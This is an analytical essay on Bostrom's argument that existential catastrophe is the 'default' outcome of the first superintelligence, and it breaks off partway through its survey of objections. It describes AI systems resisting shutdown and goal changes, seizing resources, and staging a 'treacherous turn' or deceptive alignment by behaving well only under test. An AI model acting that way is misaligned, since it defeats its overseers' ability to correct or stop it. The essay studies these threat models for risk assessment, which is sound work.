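# Is catastrophe the default outcome of the first superintelligence? How to test the argument

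## The argument and the terms it uses

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, about what might happen if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves. By the end of chapter 7, Bostrom has defended three general claims about the power the first such machine might hold, the goals it could have, and what those goals would give it reason to do. He joins them into a single argument in chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?"

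Bostrom combines the parts of the argument in one short paragraph. The first superintelligence, he writes, "may shape the future of Earth-originating life", "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals" (aims unlike those of human beings), and "would likely have instrumental reasons to pursue open-ended resource acquisition", because more matter and energy would help with nearly any aim. He adds that human bodies consist of useful resources ("conveniently located atoms") and that people depend on many more nearby resources to survive and flourish. He concludes that the outcome could easily be that humanity soon dies out. Katja Grace and two co-authors reproduce the paragraph in *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a page on the wiki of the research group AI Impacts ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). They count this reasoning among the most common grounds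 for expecting superhuman AI to put humanity's existence at risk.

### The first-mover premise

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. The definition does not depend on whether a superintelligence is conscious. Bostrom leaves that question open because he is interested in what a superintelligence would cause.

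Such a system might gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other assets large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder could then suppress all rivals and form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A world democracy, a tyranny or a single dominant AI would all count as singletons. The first-mover premise is the claim that the first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage and so shape the future.

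Bostrom's main reason for it is speed. He treats the rate at which an AI improves as the design effort going into the system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. After a point he calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. If the difficulty stays constant and the AI puts all its ability into improving itself, its ability grows exponentially.

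Bostrom gives an example in which a project needs a year to take its AI from human level to strong superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. Reaching the crossover takes the first nine months, and the rest of the journey takes three. The leader then finishes in month twelve, while the rival does not reach the crossover until month fifteen. In the three months between, the leader has a superintelligence and the rival has a system that still relies mainly on its engineers. Bostrom thinks the leader could use this time to disable its competitors for good. If the transition took decades, he would expect several projects to pass through it together, with perhaps none of them able to dominate the others.

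### The orthogonality thesis

Power on that scale would be less alarming if its holder wished people well and understood what was good for them. Much therefore depends on the holder's goals, and Bostrom distinguishes two kinds. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. For someone who saves money to travel, money is an instrumental goal, and travel is a final goal if they want it for its own sake. A machine "wants" a result in this sense if it picks its actions according to how well they bring that result about, whether or not it feels anything.

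The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures intelligence and motivation as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at each point. One of his examples is an AI whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such an AI might plan well or badly, and greater intelligence would only make it better at counting sand.

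Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system whose goal is to count grains of sand might fall short of wisdom, and perhaps of full rationality, and still have a great deal of this skill. He therefore rejects the objection that a truly intelligent being would see that such a goal is pointless. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

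The thesis also allows for a benevolent superintelligence. Building one requires value loading, which means getting an AI to have the final goals its makers intend. Bostrom thinks some goals are far easier to load than others. A programmer can easily write code that counts how many digits of pi a computer has stored, but not code that reliably measures human flourishing or global justice. He therefore holds that "absent a special effort" the first superintelligence may end up with some random or crudely simple goal.

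### The instrumental convergence thesis

The instrumental convergence thesis suggests why even a machine that counts sand might be dangerous. It is the claim that some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so agents of many kinds are likely to pursue them. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the example of a robot that plays chess. He argued that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off and will try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. Nobody has to give the robot a desire to survive or steal, because it can't win games while switched off, and extra computing power is useful for chess.

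Bostrom lists five convergent goals. The first is survival, because an agent that continues to exist can keep working toward its final goal. The second is keeping that final goal unchanged, because the agent is more likely to achieve it if nobody alters it. The other three are clearer thinking, better technology and more resources, which help an agent achieve almost any goal.

Bostrom does not suppose that this holds for every goal in every situation. He notes that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to gather and use them, or for one competing with others as powerful as itself. A superintelligent singleton has neither problem. The first-mover premise therefore supports the argument in two ways. Being first gives the superintelligence the power to act on its instrumental goals, and it removes some of the circumstances in which gathering resources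 would not be worth the effort.

### The digits of pi and the paperclips

Bostrom illustrates the combination with an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimal expansion of pi. The digits never run out, so each additional processor lets the AI calculate more of them. Processors take matter and energy to build and run. The Earth has plenty of both, but people use a good part of these resources and are themselves made of matter. People might also try to switch the AI off or change its goal, and either would mean fewer digits. The AI therefore has two reasons to act against people, even if it doesn't hate them.

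Each of the three claims fills a gap in this story. According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence need not outgrow so empty a goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, even so modest a goal could lead it to harm people. If it also had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody would be strong enough to stop it. Bostrom grants that cooperation could be the best policy for such an AI in some circumstances, for instance if promoting human welfare were the surest way to get more digits. But he argues that the AI would have no reason to keep cooperating once it expected more digits from a world without people.

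In the paperclip case, a factory owner gives an AI that manages production the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI converts first the Earth and then growing portions of the observable universe into paperclips and factories for making them. The owner did want paperclips and would have been pleased with the early results. The trouble arises because the goal was to make "as many as possible" and the AI was able to pursue it literally.

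An obvious fix is to limit the goal. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips, and argues that even this limit may not make it stop. He assumes that the AI maximizes expected utility. For each action, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the AI has made its million paperclips but sees a one-in-a-billion chance that it miscounted. Making more would lower the chance that it has fallen short, while stopping would not. Because the AI is assumed to care about nothing else that the extra production might harm or use up, even this tiny gain is a reason to continue.

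Asking for exactly one million paperclips removes the reason to make more, but the AI can still count the ones it has, inspect them for defects, and build more computers to check its reasoning for errors. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom makes the same argument with a goal of only 32 paperclips, and states that it holds only if the agent has no better use for its effort and loses nothing relevant by acquiring the extra resources. He claims that people find it much easier to convince themselves they have solved the problem than to solve it, not that it has no solution.

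Either story ends in what Bostrom calls an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A catastrophe in this sense need not kill everyone. In a note to the chapter, he adds futures in which humanity survives in some highly unsatisfactory state. He also mentions dangers on the way to superintelligence, such as a war between countries racing to build it, but chapter 8's argument does not cover these.

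### Where the argument came from, and how Bostrom words it

Much of the material is older than the book. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with harmless goals may still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) warned against reading human motives into other minds. Bostrom's premise about human atoms closely resembles Yudkowsky's remark, quoted in *But why would the AI kill us*, that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Bostrom credited Omohundro with the underlying idea when he set out both theses in 2012. The conclusion of that paper reappears, nearly word for word, in the middle of the argument in chapter 8, where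 the first-mover premise now comes before it.

A few words did change between the 2012 paper and the 2014 book. The paper calls the goal of calculating pi "probably technically easier" to build into a superintelligence than a humane one, and the book calls it "in fact technically a lot easier". The book also says that the instrumental convergence thesis "entails" a conclusion that the paper said it "suggests". The argument of chapter 8 is still hedged. Bostrom writes that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have alien goals and "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources. He says he can see the outlines of an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", and he admits that it has loose ends.

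Retellings of the argument tend to be firmer than Bostrom's own version. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's main arguments, keeps the phrase "plausible default outcome" for the conclusion. But in an earlier step he describes a superintelligent system as "likely to bring under control all resources on Earth", and he extends the convergence thesis to all superintelligent systems whatever their final goals, while Bostrom wrote of a wide range of goals. AI Impacts's version concludes that superhuman AI is "likely to bring about an extinction-level bad future, by default". AI Impacts calls the argument suggestive but not watertight, and states it for a population of AI systems instead of a single front-runner.

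### Two objections that Bostrom raises himself

Bostrom concedes that it might seem hard to believe that a project would release a superintelligence without strong grounds for trusting it, or that the rest of society would let it do so.

One objection is that the makers would first test the AI in a closed environment and let it out only if it behaved in a friendly and responsible way. Bostrom answers that an AI with harmful goals would also have reason to behave well while it was weak and to stop once it was strong, a change he calls the treacherous turn.

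The other objection is that the makers would give the AI good goals. His answer is that value loading is hard, because the most efficient way to achieve a goal that sounds safe, such as making people smile, may be one its makers would detest. The objection also raises a question about his phrase "absent a special effort". Anyone building a superintelligence has every reason to make such an effort over its goals, so it is unclear whether an outcome that the effort might prevent should still count as the default.

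### The steps in judging the argument

The work of judging the argument falls into seven steps, and the later ones depend on how the earlier ones come out.

1. Decide what "default" means. The word could refer to what will probably happen, or only to what would happen if nobody took precautions, and evidence against one claim may leave the other untouched.
2. Write the argument out as premises and a conclusion, and check whether the conclusion follows. Bostrom leaves some of what it needs unsaid.
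3. Check what the orthogonality thesis contributes, given that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.
4. Judge how likely value loading is to fail when developers are trying to make it succeed.
5. Test whether arbitrary goals lead an agent to seek power, which is a stronger claim than that power would be useful to it.
6. Ask whether the result would be an existential catastrophe, and what the AI's being first adds to the danger.
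7. Put probabilities on the premises and see what they imply together.

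## Decide what "default" means

Bostrom uses the word "default" in the title and conclusion of chapter 8 but doesn't define it there. The word has several ordinary meanings, and people switch between them without noticing. Suppose a landlord warns a tenant that "by default" the pipes will freeze in January. She may mean that they will probably freeze, or that they will freeze if nobody turns the heating on, or if the heating breaks down. If she has never seen the house, she may mean only that she assumes pipes will freeze until she learns more about a house. Or she may want the tenant to treat the pipes as unsafe until a plumber has checked them. Replying that the heating is on would answer some of these warnings, but not the one about the heating breaking down.

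The claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of superintelligence can have the same five meanings:

1. The forecast reading: catastrophe is the most probable outcome, all things considered.
2. The no-special-effort reading: catastrophe will probably follow if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it.
3. The failed-loading reading: catastrophe will probably follow if value loading fails, so that the AI has final goals its makers did not intend.
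4. The unknown-goals reading: catastrophe, or behavior that leads to it, is what to expect from a capable agent whose goals nobody knows.
5. The burden-of-proof reading: people should presume that a superintelligence would be catastrophic until its developers show otherwise.

### Who uses each reading

The forecast reading is common in summaries of Bostrom. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) gives one step of his reasoning as "The default outcome is (very likely) doom", which is much firmer than Bostrom's "a plausible default outcome". Some people do hold the firmer view. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that if anyone builds a superintelligence, "the most likely outcome" is that everybody on Earth dies. His forecast is conditional on somebody building one, and he hopes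 nobody will. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, attributes the view that extinction is the default outcome to "a small but vocal contingent of pessimists".

AI Impacts explicitly uses the no-special-effort reading. Its version of the argument lists "Inaction" among the assumptions, meaning that nobody takes any further special action to reduce existential risk from superhuman AI. Grace and her co-authors say they assume this because the argument is supposed to help people decide whether to act, not because they think action is unlikely. A doctor reasons the same way when telling a patient what an infection will do without antibiotics.

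The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, attaches a different condition. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) describes extinction as the default outcome "if governments do not intervene to halt development". Under this condition, technical safety work by the companies would not change the default without a government halt.

Bostrom's stories about the digits of pi and the paperclips fit the failed-loading reading. Each begins with a machine that already has a goal no sensible person would want it to have, and shows what follows. Neither indicates how often such machines would arise.

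The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses the unknown-goals reading in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He asks whether a rational agent would have a "default tendency" to seek power under most possible final goals. If so, someone who knew nothing about an agent's final goals could still predict something about its behavior. To get from this tendency to a catastrophic risk, he adds two premises: that developers would find it hard to be very confident, before releasing an agent, that they had trained the tendency out of it, and that a superhuman agent that valued power as a means would endanger humanity. He does not commit himself to the whole argument, because he thinks it is unclear whether aligning AI agents (getting them to want what people want them to want) will be hard.

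Developers may also know more about a system's goals than the unknown-goals reading assumes. Bales and colleagues, following the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, note that human intentions, technical limits and training materials will probably constrain the goals of real systems. What holds for most possible goals may therefore not hold for the goals that developers actually produce. Bales and colleagues add that anyone with strong reasons to think this constraint is an illusion should state them more clearly.

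The burden-of-proof reading differs from the others because it concerns what people should do while they are uncertain. A court that presumes a defendant innocent isn't estimating that most defendants are innocent. MIRI takes this kind of position when it opposes building superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. Others put the burden on the people giving the warning. A review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls its central thesis "unproven" because it depends on three questions they have not settled, the first being how hard alignment is. MIRI could agree that those questions are open and still hold that the people who want to build superintelligence should have to answer them.

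### Bostrom's later use of the word

Five years after the book, Bostrom used "by default" again in a paper on dangerous technology, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), this time with a condition attached. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilization that invents it. The wording implies that something can happen by default but not invariably.

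Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks a civilization like ours would be very unlikely to survive that discovery intact. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization "by default, i.e. unless it has exited the 'semi-anarchic default condition'". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. He also describes a stricter version, about existential catastrophe, and again uses the words "by default". He adds that the hypothesis "does not imply that civilization is doomed", since the world might leave the condition in time.

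In the 2019 paper, Bostrom uses "default" for a disaster that is close to certain under one condition, and he leaves open whether that condition will last. This is good evidence that he can use the word without making a forecast, but weaker evidence about what he meant in 2014. The later paper has a different subject, and the exception it names is much stronger policing and global governance. The nearest thing to an "unless" in chapter 8 is the phrase "absent a special effort", and that effort concerns the AI's goals. A note to the 2019 paper does discuss superintelligence, but as a race in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to somebody more reckless. The solution to that problem would be an agreement among developers. So the paper supports adding some "unless" to the sentence, but it doesn't show which one.

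In Chapter 8, Bostrom answers the objections about testing the AI and giving it good goals. He could have granted both objections if he were describing only a world in which nobody makes a special effort. His replies matter only if the danger extends to projects that do try. His conclusion therefore seems stronger than the no-special-effort reading, though "plausible" makes it weaker than a forecast that catastrophe will probably happen.

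### How a default can be improbable

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the readings can be. The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that if value loading fails, the probability of catastrophe is 0.9, and that if it succeeds, the probability is 0.02. Suppose also that, with all the effort people will in fact make, value loading has a probability of 0.2 of failing. The total probability of catastrophe is the sum of the two ways of getting there:

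(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.02) = 0.18 + 0.016 = 0.196

In this example, a failure leads to catastrophe nine times in ten, but catastrophe happens in about one case in five overall, so the failed-loading reading is true and the forecast reading is false.

The no-special-effort reading requires another number, the probability that value loading fails when nobody tries especially hard. If that is 0.95, the total is 0.855 + 0.001, or 0.856. Someone who accepted all these figures could say without contradiction that catastrophe is the default outcome and that it probably won't happen. *Different senses of alignment by default*, an essay that sorts opinions on the subject, labels roughly this position "tractable alignment". People who hold it think that alignment will not happen on its own, but that targeted research, plausible policy changes and more concern for safety inside the companies could be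 enough to avoid catastrophe.

If the other two figures stay fixed, the total exceeds one half only when the probability of failure exceeds about 0.55. So someone who argues that catastrophe is likely has to show both that misaligned superintelligence would be deadly and that value loading will fail more often than not when well-funded developers are trying to make it succeed.

The 0.02, which covers catastrophes that happen even when the AI has exactly the goals its makers intended, may also be too low. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence will confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than loss of control over an AI. AI Impacts points out that different parties could give different goals to different systems, and that the safest systems might not be the ones that spread. A reader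 persuaded by these arguments might replace 0.02 with 0.3. The total would then be 0.42, and more than half of it would come from cases in which value loading succeeded.

### Keeping the definition of failure separate from catastrophe

The failed-loading reading is a claim about the world only if "failure" is defined without reference to catastrophe. Value loading fails whenever the AI's final goals differ from the intended ones, even if those goals do no harm. If the makers want an AI to care equally about everyone and it cares slightly more about people who write to it in English, value loading has failed, but humanity may well survive.

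If we define success more loosely, as ending up with an AI that doesn't cause a catastrophe, then "If value loading fails, there will be a catastrophe" is true by definition, and no discovery about AI could count against it. In the original example, which uses invented figures, value loading fails with probability 0.2, made up of 0.18 for failures that end in catastrophe and 0.02 for harmless ones. Under the looser definition, the harmless failures count as successes, so the probability of failure drops to 0.18 and the probability of catastrophe given failure rises from 0.9 to 1. The total probability of catastrophe is still 0.196, because only the definition has changed.

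People disagree about how many failures would be harmless. At one extreme, Greg Colbourn, who advocates a global moratorium on advanced AI, writes in *P(doom|AGI) is high* (2023) that the alignment of a superintelligent AI would have to be perfect, because even the smallest flaw would lead to catastrophe. The title refers to the probability of doom if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. AI Impacts is less sure. It observes that people's goals already differ, and that an AI trained to share someone's values, though imperfect, might fall well within that range. Colbourn could be right, but the claim that every flaw is fatal needs an argument beyond a definition of "failure".

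### What counts as a special effort has changed

Whether an effort counts as special depends on what AI developers do anyway, and that has changed a great deal since 2014. Bostrom pictured a programmer writing a goal into code. According to Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026), people in the 2010s typically imagined advanced AI as an optimizer that was more competent than humans and pursued its own goals. Work on such a machine's values would have been an extra task, which a hurried or careless project might have skipped.

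Companies that make large language models now shape their systems' behavior as part of making the product, since few customers would pay for an assistant that ignored instructions. Redwood Research's 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* mentions two methods for doing this. In character training, developers train a model toward a chosen set of traits. In inoculation prompting, they explicitly request an unwanted behavior during training so that the model is less likely to learn to do it unasked. The post concludes that these methods have not solved misalignment. But developers do use them, and a project that did no work of this kind would be unusual.

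Whether a claim about what happens "by default" is true can therefore depend on the baseline. In the table, the invented probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.02, and only the amount of effort included in the baseline changes.

| Effort included in the baseline | Probability that value loading fails | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No work on the AI's goals | 0.95 | 0.856 |
| The alignment training that developers do as routine | 0.5 | 0.46 |
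| All the effort that people will in fact make | 0.2 | 0.196 |

On these figures, catastrophe is more likely than not only in the first row. In the last row, the baseline includes everything anyone will do, so the no-special-effort reading becomes the forecast reading. A claim about the default is clear only if it gives a date and lists the efforts it excludes. When AI Impacts assumes no "further" special action, for example, it apparently includes whatever people were already doing in 2024.

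If "default" in the 2014 argument means what happens when developers make no special effort, good behavior in today's models does not refute the argument, because developers worked hard to produce that behavior. But hardly anyone would now run a project without such effort. A writer who wants to warn about actual projects has to argue that routine alignment training will not be enough.

MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", so its baseline already includes present training. *Alignment will happen by default*, a post from November 2025, starts from a similar baseline but concludes that getting AI systems to do what people intend "is basically happening". David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* also assumes ordinary training. It discusses deceptive alignment, in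 which an AI behaves well during training to protect a hidden goal, and argues among other things that the usual way of training a model to predict text gives it little reason to develop long-term goals. Unlike many other disputes about the default, this one is about what current methods can do, so evidence about those methods could in principle settle it.

### How the two sides talk past each other

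The meaning of "default" changes several times in the long exchange under Colbourn's 2023 post. Colbourn means the post's subtitle, "why the default outcome of AGI is doom", as a forecast. He puts the probability at about 90%, and later considers replacing "default" in the title with "most likely". But in the comments he writes that he is not arguing that "we are doomed by default", because he is fairly optimistic that people can stop AGI from being built. His forecast, like Soares's, assumes that somebody builds it.

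One commenter breaks the argument into three claims. The first is that powerful AI systems, if misaligned, will exploit any weakness in their makers' safeguards. The second is that any training method that could produce a misaligned AI will do so. The third is that society will probably choose such a method unless its way of choosing is watertight. The commenter accepts the first and asks for reasons to believe the other two. Colbourn replies that the first is "enough for doom by default" and that the other two are red herrings.

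Colbourn is right on the failed-loading reading, since the first claim is all he needs. But the commenter is asking about the forecast, which also depends on how often developers end up with a misaligned system. Colbourn then adds that an AI is always misaligned to begin with, because aligned goals are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, which is reasoning from the unknown-goals reading. The commenter agrees that the target is small but answers that "we aren't picking at random", since developers are aiming at it. Colbourn addresses their aim only late in the exchange. He argues that developers must succeed on the first try with a transformative system and haven't aligned even the weak systems they have, which is his most relevant reply.

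In the same discussion, Colbourn and a critic each treat their own starting point as the one that stands until somebody refutes it. Colbourn complains that Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a 2022 report on AI systems that seek power, starts by assuming people will be fine and then lists what would have to go wrong. The critic answers that Colbourn starts by assuming doom and has not argued for it either. Colbourn offers up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that the probability of doom is 10% or less, and the critic objects that nobody has a detailed technical argument for a higher figure. Another commenter objects to Colbourn's recommendation of a "security mindset", the habit of looking for every way a system could fail. The commenter says this habit is sensible for an engineer who wants to prevent failures, but is not a way to estimate how probable they are.

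The "default" in *Deadly by Default* (Sabien, 2024) includes safety training, so pointing out that companies train their systems to behave well doesn't answer its argument. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI but wrote the primer in a personal capacity, describes developers testing many systems and keeping the ones that behave as they want. He argues that this process can't distinguish a system that has the desired goal from one that has another goal and pursues the desired one only under test conditions. To answer him, a critic has to show that training shapes a system's goals and not only its behavior under test.

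Sabien's wording also shifts. He writes that certain behaviors, such as gaining power and resisting changes to one's goals, will appear "by default" in most sufficiently sophisticated agents, which fits the unknown-goals reading. Elsewhere he asks the reader to assume that AI systems won't care about people "unless we manage to make them", and to take plausible risks very seriously until somebody can rule them out. A reader can accept that advice without thinking that catastrophe is probable.

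In the comments on *The Problem* on the online forum LessWrong, a defender of MIRI gives another reason for talking about defaults. The defender thinks nobody can say much with confidence about the years before superintelligence, and says a similar intuition leads MIRI to speak of "default outcomes" instead of detailed scenarios. A critic replies that those years may change the outcome. If AI systems of roughly human ability exist for three years before far more capable ones arrive, people could use them for safety research, and the critic thinks a takeover would then be about a third as likely. The critic has the stronger argument on this point. An estimate can reasonably start by leaving out what is hard to predict, but if the omitted events would lower the probability of catastrophe, the estimate is too high to serve as a forecast.

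### Which reading to use for which decision

A foundation deciding whether to fund research on value loading should use the no-special-effort reading, with a baseline that includes everything others will do without its money. In the invented example, the probability of catastrophe is 0.46 with routine training and 0.196 with all the effort people will actually make. If the foundation is paying for the extra effort, its money buys this reduction. The forecast alone would mislead the foundation, because it may be low only because the forecaster assumes somebody will pay for the research.

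A government deciding whether to let anyone build a superintelligence needs to estimate the probability of catastrophe if somebody builds one with the precautions that developers would really take. That probability can matter even if it is below one half. Few governments would license a power station with a 0.196 probability of destroying the country. One of Colbourn's commenters similarly argues that a risk above 10% is already unacceptable and much easier to defend than Colbourn's 90%. Colbourn answers that the higher figure has a different practical effect, because it makes the race to build AGI a "suicide race" that developers have a selfish reason to leave. Bales and colleagues advise treating the arguments for catastrophe as attempts to show that it is plausible, and plausibility may be enough for a decision with stakes this high.

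A company with a finished model faces the narrower problem of how much to spend on monitoring and containment in case its alignment training didn't work. The failed-loading reading is useful here because it describes the harm an undetected failure would do. The unknown-goals reading becomes useful if the company has little trustworthy evidence about its model's goals, for instance because the model can detect when it is being tested. As the company learns more about the model's actual goals, it should rely less on what most possible agents would do.

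The burden-of-proof reading suits a regulator writing the rules for a license, who has to decide who must produce evidence of safety, how much is enough, and what happens if nobody can produce it. Medicines regulators make a company show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and they would do so even if most new drugs were harmless, because a mistake can kill people. A regulator could put the same burden on AI developers while thinking that catastrophe is unlikely, so the rule would not be evidence that catastrophe is likely.

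## Write the argument out and check whether the conclusion follows

Bostrom makes his argument in ordinary paragraphs, so a reader who wants to check it has to list its premises and conclusion. An argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. "All fish can fly, and trout are fish, so trout can fly" is valid, even though trout can't fly. Changing "all fish" to "some fish" makes the argument invalid, and it would still be invalid if trout could fly.

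### Three reconstructions

John Danaher, a law lecturer at NUI Galway, worked through the book in a series of posts in 2014, one of which appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He divides the argument into two stages. The first combines the first-mover premise, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis to reach Bostrom's summary of what the first superintelligence may be like. The second adds that people consist of useful resources and depend on many more, which leads to the conclusion that the first superintelligence could have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction. A year later, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher gave the same three premises and mentioned that he didn't entirely agree with them.

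The table compares his version with Betz's argument map and the AI Impacts page.

| Part of the argument | Danaher | Betz | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage | A superintelligence has the means to control any resources on Earth, including people | Superhuman AI systems would control enough of the future to get their way, or at least to take control from people |
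| Goals | Almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal | Intelligence is largely independent of final goals | Goal-directed systems will probably prefer outcomes as bad as human extinction |
| Resources | A superintelligence is likely to seek resources, among other instrumental goals | All superintelligent systems are likely to seek as many resources as possible | No separate premise, but a reason for expecting bad goals |
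| Harm to people | A separate premise about human bodies and needs | Part of the take-over step | Part of the premise about power |
| Conclusion | Catastrophe could happen | A take-over is "likely", so catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" | Catastrophe is "likely", by default |

Danaher stays closest to the book, and his conclusion is so cautious that a reader could accept it and still expect things to go well. But he seems to mean something stronger. In the IEET post, he treats the possibility that careful programmers could give the AI safe goals as an objection to the conclusion. If an argument is valid, anyone who accepts all its premises has to accept its conclusion. So if careful programming counts against the conclusion but not against any of the premises, the conclusion goes further than the premises do.

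In Betz's map, the gap comes earlier, between the claim that a superintelligence has the means to control all resources on Earth and the claim that it is likely to do so. A locksmith has the means to get into most houses in town but isn't likely to burgle them. The instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to supply the motive, but an arrow on the map means only that one claim supports another. Elsewhere on the map, Betz uses numbered steps to write out an argument for starting serious research early, but he leaves the take-over argument as a single box, so a reader can't tell whether its support is enough. His last step, from "likely" to "plausible", is valid because anything likely is also plausible.

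AI Impacts has a premise that the other two lack, about which goals AI systems will probably have. This makes it much easier to reach a conclusion about what is likely, but there is still a small gap between two of the premises. One is that at least *some* superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. The other is about what happens if *most* superhuman systems have bad goals. Suppose that only one system in twenty pursues goals, and that all of those goals are terrible. Then most systems don't have bad goals, so the second premise doesn't apply and the argument implies nothing about the future. AI Impacts could close the gap with its remark that competition may favor less safe systems, but it doesn't list this as a premise.

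The page also calls the conclusion "likely" in the heading, but the text underneath gives it a "non-negligible probability", because nobody knows how likely the premises are. These descriptions are compatible if catastrophe is likely *given* the premises, and someone who doubts the premises should think catastrophe less likely overall.

A weaker conclusion needs fewer premises. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a version with only two: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. (Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, the philosophers who formulated this version, think "intelligence" changes meaning between the two premises.) The conclusion is only that superintelligent AI "poses an existential risk". An uncontrollable machine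 that might have any goal is arguably a risk whether or not most goals favor gathering resources.

### What the hedges allow

Bostrom hedges each premise differently in his summary, using "may" for power, "could easily" for alien goals and "would likely" for reasons to gather resources. A conclusion that depends on all three can't be more certain than the least certain of them. If a friend may come to dinner, and would likely bring wine if she came, it follows that she may bring wine, but not that she probably will.

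Taken strictly, "may" would support only the conclusion that catastrophe may happen. But chapter 8 opens with the slightly stronger claim that the first superintelligence "might well" get a decisive strategic advantage, and "might well" is about as strong as "could easily".

Even "could easily" assumes that the separate possibilities can occur together, which doesn't follow from each being possible. Suppose that only very careful projects could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, and that only careless projects produce alien goals. Before anyone knew which kind of project would finish first, it would be true that the first superintelligence might dominate the world and true that it might have alien goals, but both could not happen. Nothing in the book suggests that the world is like this, and a project in a hurry could be both careless and first. So it is reasonable to accept that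 catastrophe could easily happen, as Bostrom's summary concludes, but the hedged premises don't support the claim that anyone should expect it.

Readers often miss this difference. In a review article with the same main title as the book, *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) complains that people discuss such arguments as if they showed that terrible outcomes were likely, when they show only that they are possible. Quillette's outline, for example, changes "might" to "will" for the decisive strategic advantage. It also explains "orthogonal to" as "at variance with" human goals, but the orthogonality thesis is about how goals relate to intelligence, and it allows an AI's goals to match ours perfectly.

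### Three worlds without a catastrophe

We can show that a stronger conclusion doesn't follow by describing a world in which the three premises are true and the conclusion is false. In each world below, the first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, minds with almost any goal are possible, and resources are useful for a wide range of goals. The harmless outcome also has to be the normal one, since surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. So if developers in these worlds could build the first superintelligence a hundred times, it would turn out harmless nearly every time.

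In the worlds below, humanity survives although all three of Bostrom's premises are true. These worlds differ from the "survival stories" that *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and Goldstein) sorts into types. The paper's argument for catastrophe is that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. That argument is valid, so if humanity survives, at least one of its premises is false.

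**Ordinary training produces benign goals.** In this world, the first superintelligence wants people to live well and run their own affairs. It gathers resources, such as laboratories and power stations, to cure diseases, and it uses its lead to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Somebody could have built a paperclip maximizer, but nobody did. Bostrom's phrase "could easily" may even be true here, in the sense that any driver could easily steer into oncoming traffic, though hardly any do.

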